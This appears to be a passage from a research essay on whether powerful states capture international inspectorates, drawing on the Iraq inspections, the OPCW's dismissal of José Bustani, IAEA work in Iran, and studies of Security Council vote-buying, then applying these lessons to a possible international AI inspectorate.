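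UNSCOM's findings held up better than its reputation. A panel of experts that the Council appointed in 1999 concluded that the inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). They had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, and supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. Serious gaps remained in the account of the biological programme, which Iraq had concealed until 1995. The United States had exploited UNSCOM's access, but there is no good evidence that it gained lasting control over UNSCOM's findings, so the case falls short of capture.

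### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that states keep to the treaty banning chemical weapons, which took effect in 1997. In May 2000 the member states reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign.

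Bustani refused, and in March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against, and eighteen abstained. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28. The United States asked for a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a seat. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia were among those against, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

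The Executive Council required the support of two-thirds of all its members, but the Conference required only two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which excluded abstentions. The American motion therefore passed in the Conference with 87% of 55 votes, although only a third of the OPCW's 145 members had supported it. It would have needed 97 votes under the Executive Council's rule. The motion that failed in March would have passed under the Conference's rule, with 77%. Governments that disliked the dismissal but did not want to offend the United States could abstain in either forum, but an abstention helped Bustani only in the Executive Council.

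The United States also applied financial pressure. It paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and its delegation had suggested it would stop paying if Bustani stayed, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Sun Journal in 2005. The Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* reported that diplomats later said American officials had also warned that Japan and other countries would follow. The United States and Japan together covered almost half of the budget.

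Bustani played down the threat. He told the delegates that the United States had already paid half of its 12 million euros for the year, so keeping him would cost them about six million, and asked, "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?" (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session*, 2002). Diplomats' accounts make the threat credible, but the vote does not show how many governments it swayed.

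The American government said it wanted Bustani removed for mismanagement. Mahley (2002), in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, accused him of poor financial control, arbitrary treatment of staff and contempt for the Executive Council. The American ambassador also read out a private document in which Bustani appeared to offer the post of deputy director-general to an American of Washington's choice if the United States dropped the special session. Bustani answered that the external auditor had just given the OPCW a clean report and that his critics had rejected an independent inquiry. The British government told Parliament that it had voted for dismissal because Bustani had lost the confidence of many members (Hansard, 2002).

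Bustani believed that the Americans' real reason for wanting him out was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty. Iraqi membership would have allowed his inspectors to look for chemical weapons there while the American government was building a case for war on the claim that Iraq had them. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign against Bustani, ridiculed this explanation. But Avis Bohlen, a former deputy of Bolton's, told the Associated Press that Bustani's work on Iraq "made Bolton decide he had to go". Her account is more credible than an ally's would be, because she also thought that Bustani had overstepped his role. American complaints about his management may have been sincere as well. An OPCW inspection probably could not have prevented the war, since other inspectors found no weapons in Iraq a year later and the invasion still went ahead.

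Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that no court could review. In *Judgment No. 2232*, the judges rejected that argument and set the dismissal aside. They found the stated reasons "extremely vague" and ruled that members could not dismiss the head of an organisation at will. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. The judges recorded the threat over funding as part of Bustani's argument and did not rule on whether it had been made.

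The ruling came in July 2003, almost fifteen months after the vote and four months after the invasion of Iraq. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and a successor already held it. The judges awarded him his lost salary up to May 2005 and 50,000 euros in moral damages. The OPCW had to pay, so the state that had demanded his dismissal bore only its usual share of the cost. The judgment gives later directors-general a legal argument against dismissal, but a government that wants one removed quickly could accept losing such a case afterwards.

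Showing that the United States captured the OPCW would require evidence that the organization's later decisions followed American wishes, and the removal of one official is not enough. The removal may still have made later officials more careful around large contributors. That effect would be hard to detect, because a cautious director-general avoids the disputes that leave a written record.

### UNMOVIC and the IAEA in 2003

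In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), headed by Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA until 1997. Earlier that year, an expert panel had advised the Council to rely on UN employees wherever possible and to use inspections only for their stated purpose. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* links this advice to the reports of spying.

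Blix's plan followed this closely. The UN would employ and pay most staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Experts paid by their own governments could join only in special circumstances, with Blix's approval. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence only through Blix or one office, and UNMOVIC would give none back, though inspectors could ask the governments that provided it for clarification. The changes led to a loss of experience, since about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000.

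Blix also wanted inspectors to behave differently. In Intellect Interviews' *The Search for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023), he described some of UNSCOM's inspections as humiliating and said that Iraq had never stopped the IAEA's inspectors, who worked in smaller, more polite teams. He probably overstated the IAEA's access, because Arms Control Today reported in 1999 that Iraq had banned both organisations' inspections. Ekeus thought UNSCOM needed to be suspicious because Iraq had lied from the start and therefore had to prove its innocence.

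Saddam kept UNMOVIC's inspectors out of Iraq for almost three years and admitted them in November 2002, when American forces were gathering nearby. The inspectors owed their access largely to the United States, which was preparing to act without them, and not to UNMOVIC's independence.

By March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out several hundred inspections and found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but Blix did not clear Iraq. In January he told the Council that Iraq had still not truly accepted its duty to disarm. On 7 March he reported better cooperation, including the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and said that the remaining work would take months. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, went further, telling the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium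 from Niger were forged.

American leaders rejected these findings. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong. Blix later complained that American officials had tried to undermine his team by telling reporters that he had withheld information about an Iraqi drone. Iraqi officials spread a rumour that Blix collected his instructions in Washington, according to Arab News' *Blix Accuses US of Smear Campaign*. The inspectors left on American advice on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

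Supporters of the war had a reasonable point that the inspectors' failure to find weapons did not prove Iraq had none, but this argument would have justified a war whatever the inspectors reported. The 1999 panel had accepted that no inspectorate can prove the absence of things that are easy to hide, and had called the amount of doubt to tolerate a policy judgement. Iraq had also deceived inspectors about its biological weapons for four years. Neither fact was a reason to ignore ElBaradei's positive evidence that the Niger documents were forgeries.

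American-led teams searched Iraq after the invasion and found no stockpiles. David Kay, their first leader, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, an essay by a former inspector published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), opens with his remark. The prewar inspectors had come closer to the truth than the governments that disregarded them.

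The United States later tried to deny ElBaradei a third term as head of the IAEA, but almost no other governments supported it, and it dropped its opposition in June 2005. Bustani and ElBaradei had both hindered American policy on Iraq, but by 2005 other governments knew that ElBaradei had been right, and they had seen Bustani removed from the OPCW. A powerful member may be able to remove an inspectorate's head only when enough other members vote with it or abstain.

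### Iran: from compliance reports to air strikes

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA monitored the limits, including a 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment, and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to them. President Trump still withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. His main objections were that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

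These objections did not depend on the inspectors' findings. Evidence that one country is keeping an agreement cannot make another country want it. The United States could leave the agreement and restore its own sanctions, so it had no need to press the IAEA for a different finding. From 2019 Iran exceeded the agreement's limits step by step, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in bombs.

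On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors found that Iran was breaking its obligations to the agency because it had failed for years to explain traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. Nineteen states voted for it, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained. Israel attacked Iran early the next morning, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

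Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the vote, and the IAEA was due to inspect it on the day the bombing began, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The inspectors never got there, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

Iran accused the IAEA of aiding the attacks. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, "vigorously" rejected this and said nobody could believe that an agency report would set off military action (Massoud 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). He was surely right that the report did not cause the attacks, since air forces cannot prepare an operation of that size overnight. Iran's complaint is more plausible if it means that the report helped justify the strikes. Governments that wanted to defend them could cite a formal finding, issued the day before,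 by a body that Israel did not control.

That finding was narrower than the case for war, because a state can break its duty to report nuclear material without building a bomb. Grossi said on 17 June that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he had said so too late. The inspectors could not have predicted exactly how others would use their work, and concealing Iran's failures so that no one could misuse the finding would also have damaged the agency's credibility. Butler had faced a similar problem in December 1998, when bombing began a day after his report on Iraq.

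Nothing in the public record shows that the United States controlled the IAEA's findings on Iran. The United States helped draft a Board resolution and won the vote, which is ordinary influence. The IAEA's experts had documented most of the problems before Trump returned to office, and 19 governments judged that those problems amounted to a breach.

### What the bombing did to inspection

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to some sites, but not to the three the United States had bombed. By late October the agreement had not been implemented, and Iran abandoned it after UN sanctions returned and the IAEA's Board demanded more information.

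American and Israeli forces struck nuclear facilities again in the 2026 war. That September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. On 13 November the IAEA reported that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September but had no access elsewhere, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The 440-kilogram figure dates from June 2025 because no inspector has been able to measure the stock since.

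Later that month Grossi said that the agency had lost continuous knowledge of the stockpile about eighteen months earlier. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had just said that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The Security Council is also divided. Russia and China voted against holding the October session at which Grossi briefed it, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

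The missing information does not prove that Iran has diverted uranium, and Grossi has reported no sign of attempts to rebuild the damaged plants. But the strikes have left the IAEA less able to answer the question that supposedly justified them. Other governments may also have learned from the strikes that admitting inspectors does not protect a country from attack, and that an inspector's list of sites could be used to choose targets.

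### Does independence lead to bypass?

The invasion of Iraq and the American exit from the Iran deal suggest that a powerful state may act without an inspectorate it cannot control. In both cases the United States went ahead even though the inspectors stood by their own findings.

The American timetable for the invasion already left the inspectors too little time to finish, so their independence should not be blamed for the bypass. A more obedient UNMOVIC would probably have given the United States political cover for the same war. Blix and ElBaradei could not stop the invasion, but they made it harder for the United States to win votes in the Security Council. In the bargaining model, an independent inspectorate gives a state more to lose by acting alone, but a determined state may still do so.

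The Iranian case of June 2025 fits the pattern less well, because the Board's finding helped the governments that wanted to strike. A government can get this kind of political cover without capturing the inspectorate, and by Thompson's reasoning the cover is more useful if the inspectorate is independent. A government can therefore welcome an inspectorate's independence when it expects a favourable finding, and still ignore the next finding if it is unfavourable.

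Four well-known disputes are also a poor sample of inspections as a whole. Grossi told the Security Council that IAEA inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in the previous year and drawn conclusions about 179 states. Few of those conclusions caused a dispute, though in most of those states no great power strongly wanted a particular conclusion.

The pattern would be weaker if great powers that wanted to act had often held back when an independent inspectorate offered an alternative. The United States did hold back from striking Syria in 2013, and inspectors from the OPCW supervised the removal of Syria's chemical weapons, eleven years after the United States had forced out that organisation's head. But Obama already lacked support in Congress, so the removal plan offered him a way out. Inspectors may have more influence on a hesitant government that can use what they offer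 than on a determined one that they ask to wait.

### Inspecting the countries that lead in AI

In Iraq and Iran the United States was pressing inspectors to judge another country, but an AI inspectorate would have to judge the United States and China themselves. Either could bypass it by refusing to admit inspectors, instead of by invading another country. The OPCW offers a small precedent, because its inspectors visit American chemical plants. Bustani told the French newspaper Le Monde that Bolton had wanted him to overlook some American inspection results and to hire particular Americans. In his speech to the Conference, he said that an unnamed member state had tried to obtain a copy of every inspection report.

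The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. The treaty does not allow these exceptions. A similar law for AI could let a country keep inspectors out of the laboratories with the most advanced models while remaining a member in good standing.

AI inspectors would also have different evidence to work with than weapons inspectors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists among the common objections to the analogy that AI is digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands. UNSCOM could account for 817 of 819 missiles because each missile was in one place, whereas inspectors who watched a company delete one copy of a model would not know whether others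 remained. Inspectors can count chips, and aerial photographs of a data centre would show a large cooling system as clearly as the U-2 showed new ventilation on a roof. But inspectors cannot tell from a count of chips whether they are running a chatbot or training a forbidden model.

AI inspectors would have to examine code and records, or install devices that monitor the chips, and either would expose secrets. Hatz cites research by Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. AI laboratories compete commercially as well as militarily, so their owners would have two reasons to resist inspection.

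UNSCOM's relay stations illustrate the risk of relying on one state to build AI monitoring devices. The system recorded pictures and electricity use at distant sites, much as some data-centre monitors might, and the inspectorate relied on a member state's engineers to build it. Few countries could design a tamper-proof monitor for advanced chips, and those that could have the most to gain from a hidden function. Such a function might copy a rival's secrets, as the antennas reportedly did in Iraq, or make the monitors miss the designer's own training runs. In the second case, the state would have fully captured the oversight body, perhaps without the staff knowing.

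Interruptions to inspections would also do more damage in AI than in nuclear oversight. The IAEA has gone about eighteen months without continuous knowledge of Iran's uranium, but inspectors who return could still weigh and test whatever they are shown. An AI company can train several generations of models in that time and delete the records of how it did so.

Rivalry between the leading countries could help an AI inspectorate by giving each a reason to keep admitting inspectors. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so American officials who misused UNSCOM risked its reputation but had no reciprocal access to lose. If Chinese and American laboratories both admitted inspectors, each government would expect that expelling them would probably end inspections in the other country. That threat would not deter a government that lost as much by revealing its own secrets as it gained by watching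 its rival, as in the earlier worked example.

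## What statistics and survey experiments show about influence and the cost of acting alone

The disputes over Iraq, Iran and José Bustani cannot show how often powerful states get their way in more routine decisions. Economists and political scientists have looked for patterns in thousands of these decisions, mostly about aid and loans. Other researchers have asked citizens whether UN approval would change their view of a war. None of these studies covers an AI inspectorate, but they help test whether the famous cases are typical.

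### Extra aid for elected members of the Security Council

Ten of the Security Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to test whether the United States pays for votes. They collected figures on American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, which gave them 5,425 observations of one country in one year. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

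ln(aid) = *b* × seat + country effect + year effect + other controls

"Seat" is 1 in years when the country sits on the Council and 0 otherwise. The country effect compares each country with itself at other times, and the year effect removes changes in American aid that affect all countries. Because the equation uses the logarithm of aid, an estimate of 0.466 for *b* means that a seat multiplies American aid by e^0.466, or about 1.59, an increase of 59%. The estimate is imprecise and passes only the weakest of the usual tests of statistical significance. Development aid from UN agencies rose by 8%, too little to distinguish from no change.

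Without the country and year effects, members appear to receive more than four times as much American aid as non-members. Most of that gap is unrelated to votes, because regional powers such as Brazil, India and Pakistan win seats more often than small countries and differ from them in many other ways.

Rotation helps separate the effect of the seat from the effect of being an important country. A country that was becoming more prominent would probably receive more aid before its election and keep it after its term. The same would be true if the seat merely drew attention to the country's poverty. A government buying votes would start paying around the election and stop when the term ended. The percentages below, converted from the coefficients of Kuziemko and Werker, compare aid around a Council term with aid in other years.

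| Year | American aid | UN development aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after the term | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after the term | +16% | +4% |

The individual figures are uncertain. For American aid, only the increases in the election year and the second year of the term are statistically distinguishable from zero. The overall rise and fall still fits vote-buying better than the other two explanations.

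A second test used the unpredictable timing of crises. Countries plan their campaigns for a Security Council seat years ahead, so they cannot know whether their term will coincide with a war. Cameroon and Angola, for example, could not have foreseen that they would be on the Council when the United States wanted votes on Iraq in 2003. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the years with the fewest articles, but their aid rose by almost 170% in the years with the most. The increase was still more than 130% when 1990 and 1991 were excluded, so the Gulf War does not explain the result.

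The size of that increase depends on how the analysis handles years without aid. Zero has no logarithm, so the main analysis treats a country that received nothing as if it had received one dollar. A rise from nothing to $1 million then counts as a millionfold increase. When years without aid are left out, the increase in busy years falls from almost 170% to about 40%, and members in quiet years receive about 40% less than usual. The evidence that members gain more in busy years than in quiet ones is therefore much firmer than the evidence for any particular percentage.

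A typical developing country on the Council receives an estimated $16 million a year in extra American aid, rising to $45 million in an important year. Paying $45 million to each of the ten elected members would have cost the United States less than 1% of what the Gulf War cost. A state that badly wants a decision may therefore be able to buy votes cheaply, at least from poor members.

The United States may also have influenced members through a UN agency. In important years, aid from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, rose by 63% for developing countries on the Council. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. The World Food Programme, the UN refugee agency and the UN's technical assistance programme showed no clear pattern. Kuziemko and Werker caution that donors can earmark contributions to UN agencies for particular projects, so the United States may have been directing its own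 money rather than other countries'. An AI body that handed out training, equipment or computing time could give its leading donor a similar channel of influence.

### Why a weak vote is worth buying

Elected members of the UN Security Council have little formal voting power. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is the probability that a member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one at a time in random order. An elected member does this only if all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members have already joined, which happens in about 0.19% of the possible orders. The ten elected members together therefore have less than 2% of the voting power, while each permanent member has almost 20%.

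The index misrepresents the position of a state lobbying for votes, because that state usually already knows whether a permanent member will use its veto. Once all five permanent members have agreed to vote in favour, a resolution needs the votes of any four of the ten elected members. Each elected member then casts the deciding vote in one in ten of the possible voting orders, more than fifty times as often as before that agreement. If one permanent member abstains, as China did in 1990, the resolution needs five elected members.

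Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, suggest that a state may also pay for extra votes in case a supporter changes its mind, or because a nearly unanimous decision has more legitimacy than a narrow one. An AI body that decided by majority, without vetoes, would remove the permanent members' main advantage, but it would also make every small member's vote more valuable to a state with money to spend.

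### Loans from the IMF and the World Bank

A government can also reward a Council member through an organisation that it influences. Dreher and colleagues looked for this in lending by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where votes depend on economic size and five rich countries held nearly 40% of them. Their data cover 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries had an IMF programme in 28% of their years off the Council and 34% of their years on it. Comparing each country with itself reduced the difference from 6 percentage points to 4.2, or about one additional programme for every 24 years of membership. This effect is much smaller than the headline figures for American aid suggest.

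The effect appeared only in low- and middle-income countries, which are the ones that need the loans. During the Cold War, it appeared only in countries outside NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. NATO members would mostly have voted with the United States anyway, and Soviet allies would not have changed sides for a loan. If Council membership had simply made the IMF more aware of a country's problems, that country's alliances should have mattered less.

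The IMF results differ from the results for American aid in two ways. Dreher and colleagues found no significant increase in years when the Council was prominent in the news, and only the first year of a term had a clear effect, whereas American aid peaked in the second. The difference in timing may arise because the IMF negotiates programmes that last for years and releases the money in instalments, so a programme agreed in a member's first year gives the lenders some influence over that member in its second.

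Zimbabwe's experience fits that explanation. It had an IMF programme while it sat on the Council in 1992, and according to the journalist John Pilger the IMF threatened it with new conditions after it failed to support a resolution against Iraq. It then supported eleven others. An IMF spokesman told The Washington Post that such evidence was "anecdotal and circumstantial", which is true of any single case. Zimbabwe's case is also misleading about the size of loans. Dreher and colleagues found that Council membership had no effect on loan size across all countries, but Zimbabwe's loan in 1983, when it was on the Council, was almost eight times as large as its loan in 1981, when it was not. Membership did make a programme more likely and, on their evidence, reduced the number of conditions attached.

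The World Bank's lending follows a similar pattern. Across 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, Council members received more World Bank projects but not larger loans (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland 2009, *Development aid and international politics*). The major shareholders seem to find it easier to influence whether a country gets help than how much it gets, perhaps because the banks' staff calculate the amounts from economic data.

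Some votes are hard to buy. The link between Council seats and IMF programmes disappears in the Middle East and North Africa, where governments care intensely about many of the questions the Council discusses, as Yemen did in 1990. Countries with their own AI industry might see a vote on the rules for training frontier models very differently from countries without one, which would be far more numerous. Unless the countries without an AI industry came to see AI as a matter of their own security or prosperity, they might sell their votes fairly cheaply.

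### What the payments leave unexplained

Extra aid is evidence that a government wanted votes, but not that the aid changed any. Kuziemko and Werker give two reasons why it is harder to show that votes changed. Nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the money. Governments also count votes before they ask for them, so they tend to withdraw proposals that would fail, as Britain, Spain and the United States did in March 2003. Voting records therefore contain few defeats, even if sponsors often give up.

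Suppose two countries each receive an extra $20 million in aid and both vote yes. The first would have voted yes anyway and received the money as thanks, while the second changed its vote because of the money. The aid figures are identical in both cases. If most payments were like the first, the United States has been rewarding its friends, and the Council's decisions are much the same as they would have been without the money.

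In later work, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues linked American aid and multilateral loans to how members actually voted. They argue that governments choose the channel with voters at home in mind. The United States rewards friendly countries openly with its own aid, and uses international organisations to reward countries that the American public distrusts. A researcher who looked only at bilateral aid would therefore miss the payments that the government most wanted to hide. This link between money and votes still does not show whether the reward caused the vote.

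The case histories also show attempts to buy influence, but with less consistent success than these studies suggest. The payments and threats before resolution 678 in 1990 fit the general pattern. In 2003 the United States reportedly promised "rich rewards" to elected members, a phrase Kuziemko and Werker quote from a news report, but still could not assemble nine votes. The statistics average over many resolutions that most elected members cared little about. Money may work less well than those averages suggest on the most controversial questions, which would matter most to an AI body.

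Vote-buying also falls short of capture, because a state that pays ten members this year has to win over five new ones next year, and its rivals can pay too. A rich state could still buy each new group, but it would have no permanent hold on the seats. What states offer for votes may also be changing. The aid data end in 2001, and the United States closed its main development agency in 2025. A country that leads in AI could instead offer access to its chips and models, which researchers would find harder to count than aid.

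### Exceptions for friends at the IMF

Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, tested the theory of informal governance described earlier, in which the strongest member overrides the ordinary rules only in emergencies. The test used the conditions the IMF attaches to loans, such as limits on public debt or bank reforms. Stone sorted the conditions in 96 countries' programmes between 1992 and 2002 into 19 categories and counted how many applied at each review. The average in any month was six.

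Stone used American foreign aid as a sign that a country mattered to the United States, because no dataset records American officials' calls to the IMF. Countries that received American aid were 39% more likely to have a programme approved. Aid from other rich countries made no visible difference.

American aid also went with fewer conditions, but only in countries that were financially vulnerable, with heavy debt payments, a lot of short-term debt and a large dependence on trade. In a vulnerable country with a capable government, a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) reduced the range of conditions by a third, which would take an average programme from six categories to four. In countries that received no American aid, vulnerability had no effect on conditions. Stone infers that governments save their influence in Washington for emergencies and that the United States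 responds when they ask for help.

Aid recipients had fewer conditions when they got into financial difficulty, but not otherwise. This pattern is harder to explain if aid is a proxy for something else, such as a capable government that needs less supervision. That might explain only why recipients have fewer conditions in general. In a small group of countries with weak governments and little financial vulnerability, more American aid was associated with about 20% more conditions. The study is still indirect evidence of intervention, because it shows the pattern that intervention would produce but does not observe intervention directly.

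The United States held only about 17% of the votes at the IMF, and Stone traces its influence to the way the staff prepare decisions. The managing director brings a finished programme to the Executive Board, which cannot amend it and almost always approves it unanimously, so a state that wants to change the programme has to do so before the board meets. The IMF's rules keep negotiating documents from the board's members. This should protect the staff from all of them equally, but it widened the American advantage because the United States had other ways to follow and influence the negotiations. Its board member routinely interviewed the leaders of missions to Latin America before and after they travelled, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. Other members had neither the staff nor the contacts to do the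 same.

This problem would be worse at an AI inspectorate, which would have good reasons to keep its working papers secret. If one member's officials could see a draft inspection report while the others saw only the final version, that member could press for changes without its influence showing in the voting record. It might do so on behalf of an ally that hosts its companies' data centres, just as the United States obtained easier terms for its friends at the IMF.

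Stone also explains that governments gave the IMF so much freedom because its main shareholders agreed on the long-term aims of stable finances and open markets, and differed mainly over when to make exceptions. Where states expect to disagree for a long time, the weaker ones hesitate to delegate, because the strongest might capture the organisation later. In trade, for example, the World Trade Organization can judge disputes under existing rules but has much less freedom to make new ones. The leading AI powers have lasting conflicts over military and commercial advantage, so on this reasoning governments would probably give an AI body narrow powers, or none that mattered.

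### Which secretariats keep their independence

The IMF is only one organisation, and it is unusually rich. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall compared 53 international organisations to find out why some perform better than others. Lall argues that member states are a greater danger to performance than the officials whom earlier researchers blamed for escaping control and pursuing their own budgets and influence. States set up an organisation for a common purpose, but when circumstances change, each tries to use it for its own ends. An organisation should therefore perform better when it can choose its own policies without interference.

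In Lall's account, independence has three parts: officials can set the agenda by proposing policies and drafting the budget, no single member can veto decisions, and some of the money comes from sources other than governments. Lall measured each part as it appears in the organisation's written rules and, using a survey of officials, as it works in practice. The written rules should be a poor guide to practice, because no court or police force stops a government from ignoring them. To measure performance, Lall used ratings published by five donor governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden).

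Formal design can hardly explain why two UN agencies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, are rated so differently. Both have nearly universal membership, similar governing bodies, about 4,000 staff and the aim of reducing hunger. Yet in a ranking of fifty organisations based on British and Australian ratings, the World Food Programme came eighth and the Food and Agriculture Organization came fifth from the bottom.

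According to Lall, an organisation is protected in practice by technical work that governments find hard to follow and by close alliances with partners outside government, such as charities, companies and other international organisations. These partners can lobby at home against interference and supply money if a government withdraws its own. *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory*, from the University of Oxford, summarises the later, book-length version, which likewise finds that countries with narrow political interests threaten international institutions more than runaway officials do.

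The evidence calls for caution because all five evaluators are wealthy donors, whose idea of a good organisation may differ from that of the people it serves. Officials may also overstate their own independence in a survey. The comparison across organisations covers a single period, so success could be causing independence, if governments leave an organisation alone because it works. A good rating also does not rule out special influence by one state. The World Food Programme scores well, although Americans have led it since 1992.

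Bustani's removal from the OPCW supports this argument's claim that written rules offer little protection, since his fixed term and formal independence did not keep him in his job. But it counts against the claim that technical complexity offers protection, because inspecting chemical plants is highly technical work and he was still removed. Complexity makes it harder for a government to dispute a finding, but not to win a vote to dismiss the official who signs it.

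Both proposed protections could also fail for an AI oversight body. Complexity would do little to protect a secretariat that had to borrow its experts from member states. The most capable outside partners would be AI companies, which are subject to the laws of the states the body would need to resist.

### When states leave

A state that cannot get what it wants inside an organisation may leave it. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, in *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), assembled data on 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members and when other states had left. Nationalism, which many people had blamed for recent exits such as Britain's departure from the European Union, was not the main factor over the whole period.

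A state's withdrawal is linked to other states' departures, which matters for an AI body because the exit of a leading power could set off more. But the withdrawal data do not count states that refuse to join or that get their way by threatening to leave, so an organisation that gave in to every American threat would look stable.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the UN system. That is about a third of the number of withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had counted for all states since 1945. The comparison exaggerates the scale of the withdrawal, because the list included informal networks and parts of the UN that a member state cannot formally leave, such as the UN Secretariat's economic department. For those, withdrawal means that the United States stops participating in and funding them. Marco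 Rubio said that the bodies were wasteful, redundant or a threat to American sovereignty, and that some had been captured by interests opposed to those of the United States. An accusation of capture can become a state's reason for bypassing an organisation, whether or not the accusation is true.

The list of organisations the United States left included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research and cannot inspect anyone. It did not include the IAEA or the OPCW, which carry out inspections, although the United States had quarrelled with the heads of both. This fits the earlier argument that a powerful state has a reason to stay in a body that inspects its rivals. The support is weak, because the administration's hostility to climate policy is enough to explain why it left the IPCC.

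### Approval and public support for war

Governments that act without authorisation may also get less public support at home. In 2004, Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter compared how the American president's approval rating changed during military crises from 1945 to 2001, with and without Security Council support. Dreher and colleagues report that the Council's support increased the president's gain in approval by as much as nine percentage points, while other UN actions and support from regional security organisations made no significant difference.

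Nine points is a large effect for a president facing re-election, but the Council's support may not have caused all of it. The Council is more likely to back a response to an obvious invasion, such as Iraq's seizure of Kuwait, and Americans are likely to approve of that response anyway. The Council also supported few American operations in those years, so the estimate depends heavily on a handful of crises.

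Survey experiments avoid the problem of selection. Researchers describe the same imaginary crisis to everyone but tell a randomly chosen group that an international body has approved the use of force. Because the group is chosen at random, the difference in answers measures the effect of the approval. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi, Jason Reifler and Peter Feaver used this method to ask Americans about a hypothetical intervention in East Timor. Endorsement by an international institution increased support, mainly among people who valued such institutions or had little confidence in the president. Those respondents seem to have treated the endorsement as a second opinion from a source they trusted more than the president.

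The average size of such an effect can overstate how much a leader loses by acting alone. Suppose that half of the voters trust the president, and 70% of them support a war whether or not the UN approves. In the other half, which distrusts the president, approval raises support from 20% to 40%. Overall support then rises from 45% to 55%, enough for a majority, but the whole increase comes from voters who distrust the president. A president who cares mainly about loyal voters would lose little by acting without approval. One who needs votes from the opposition in Congress, or from a coalition partner, would lose much more.

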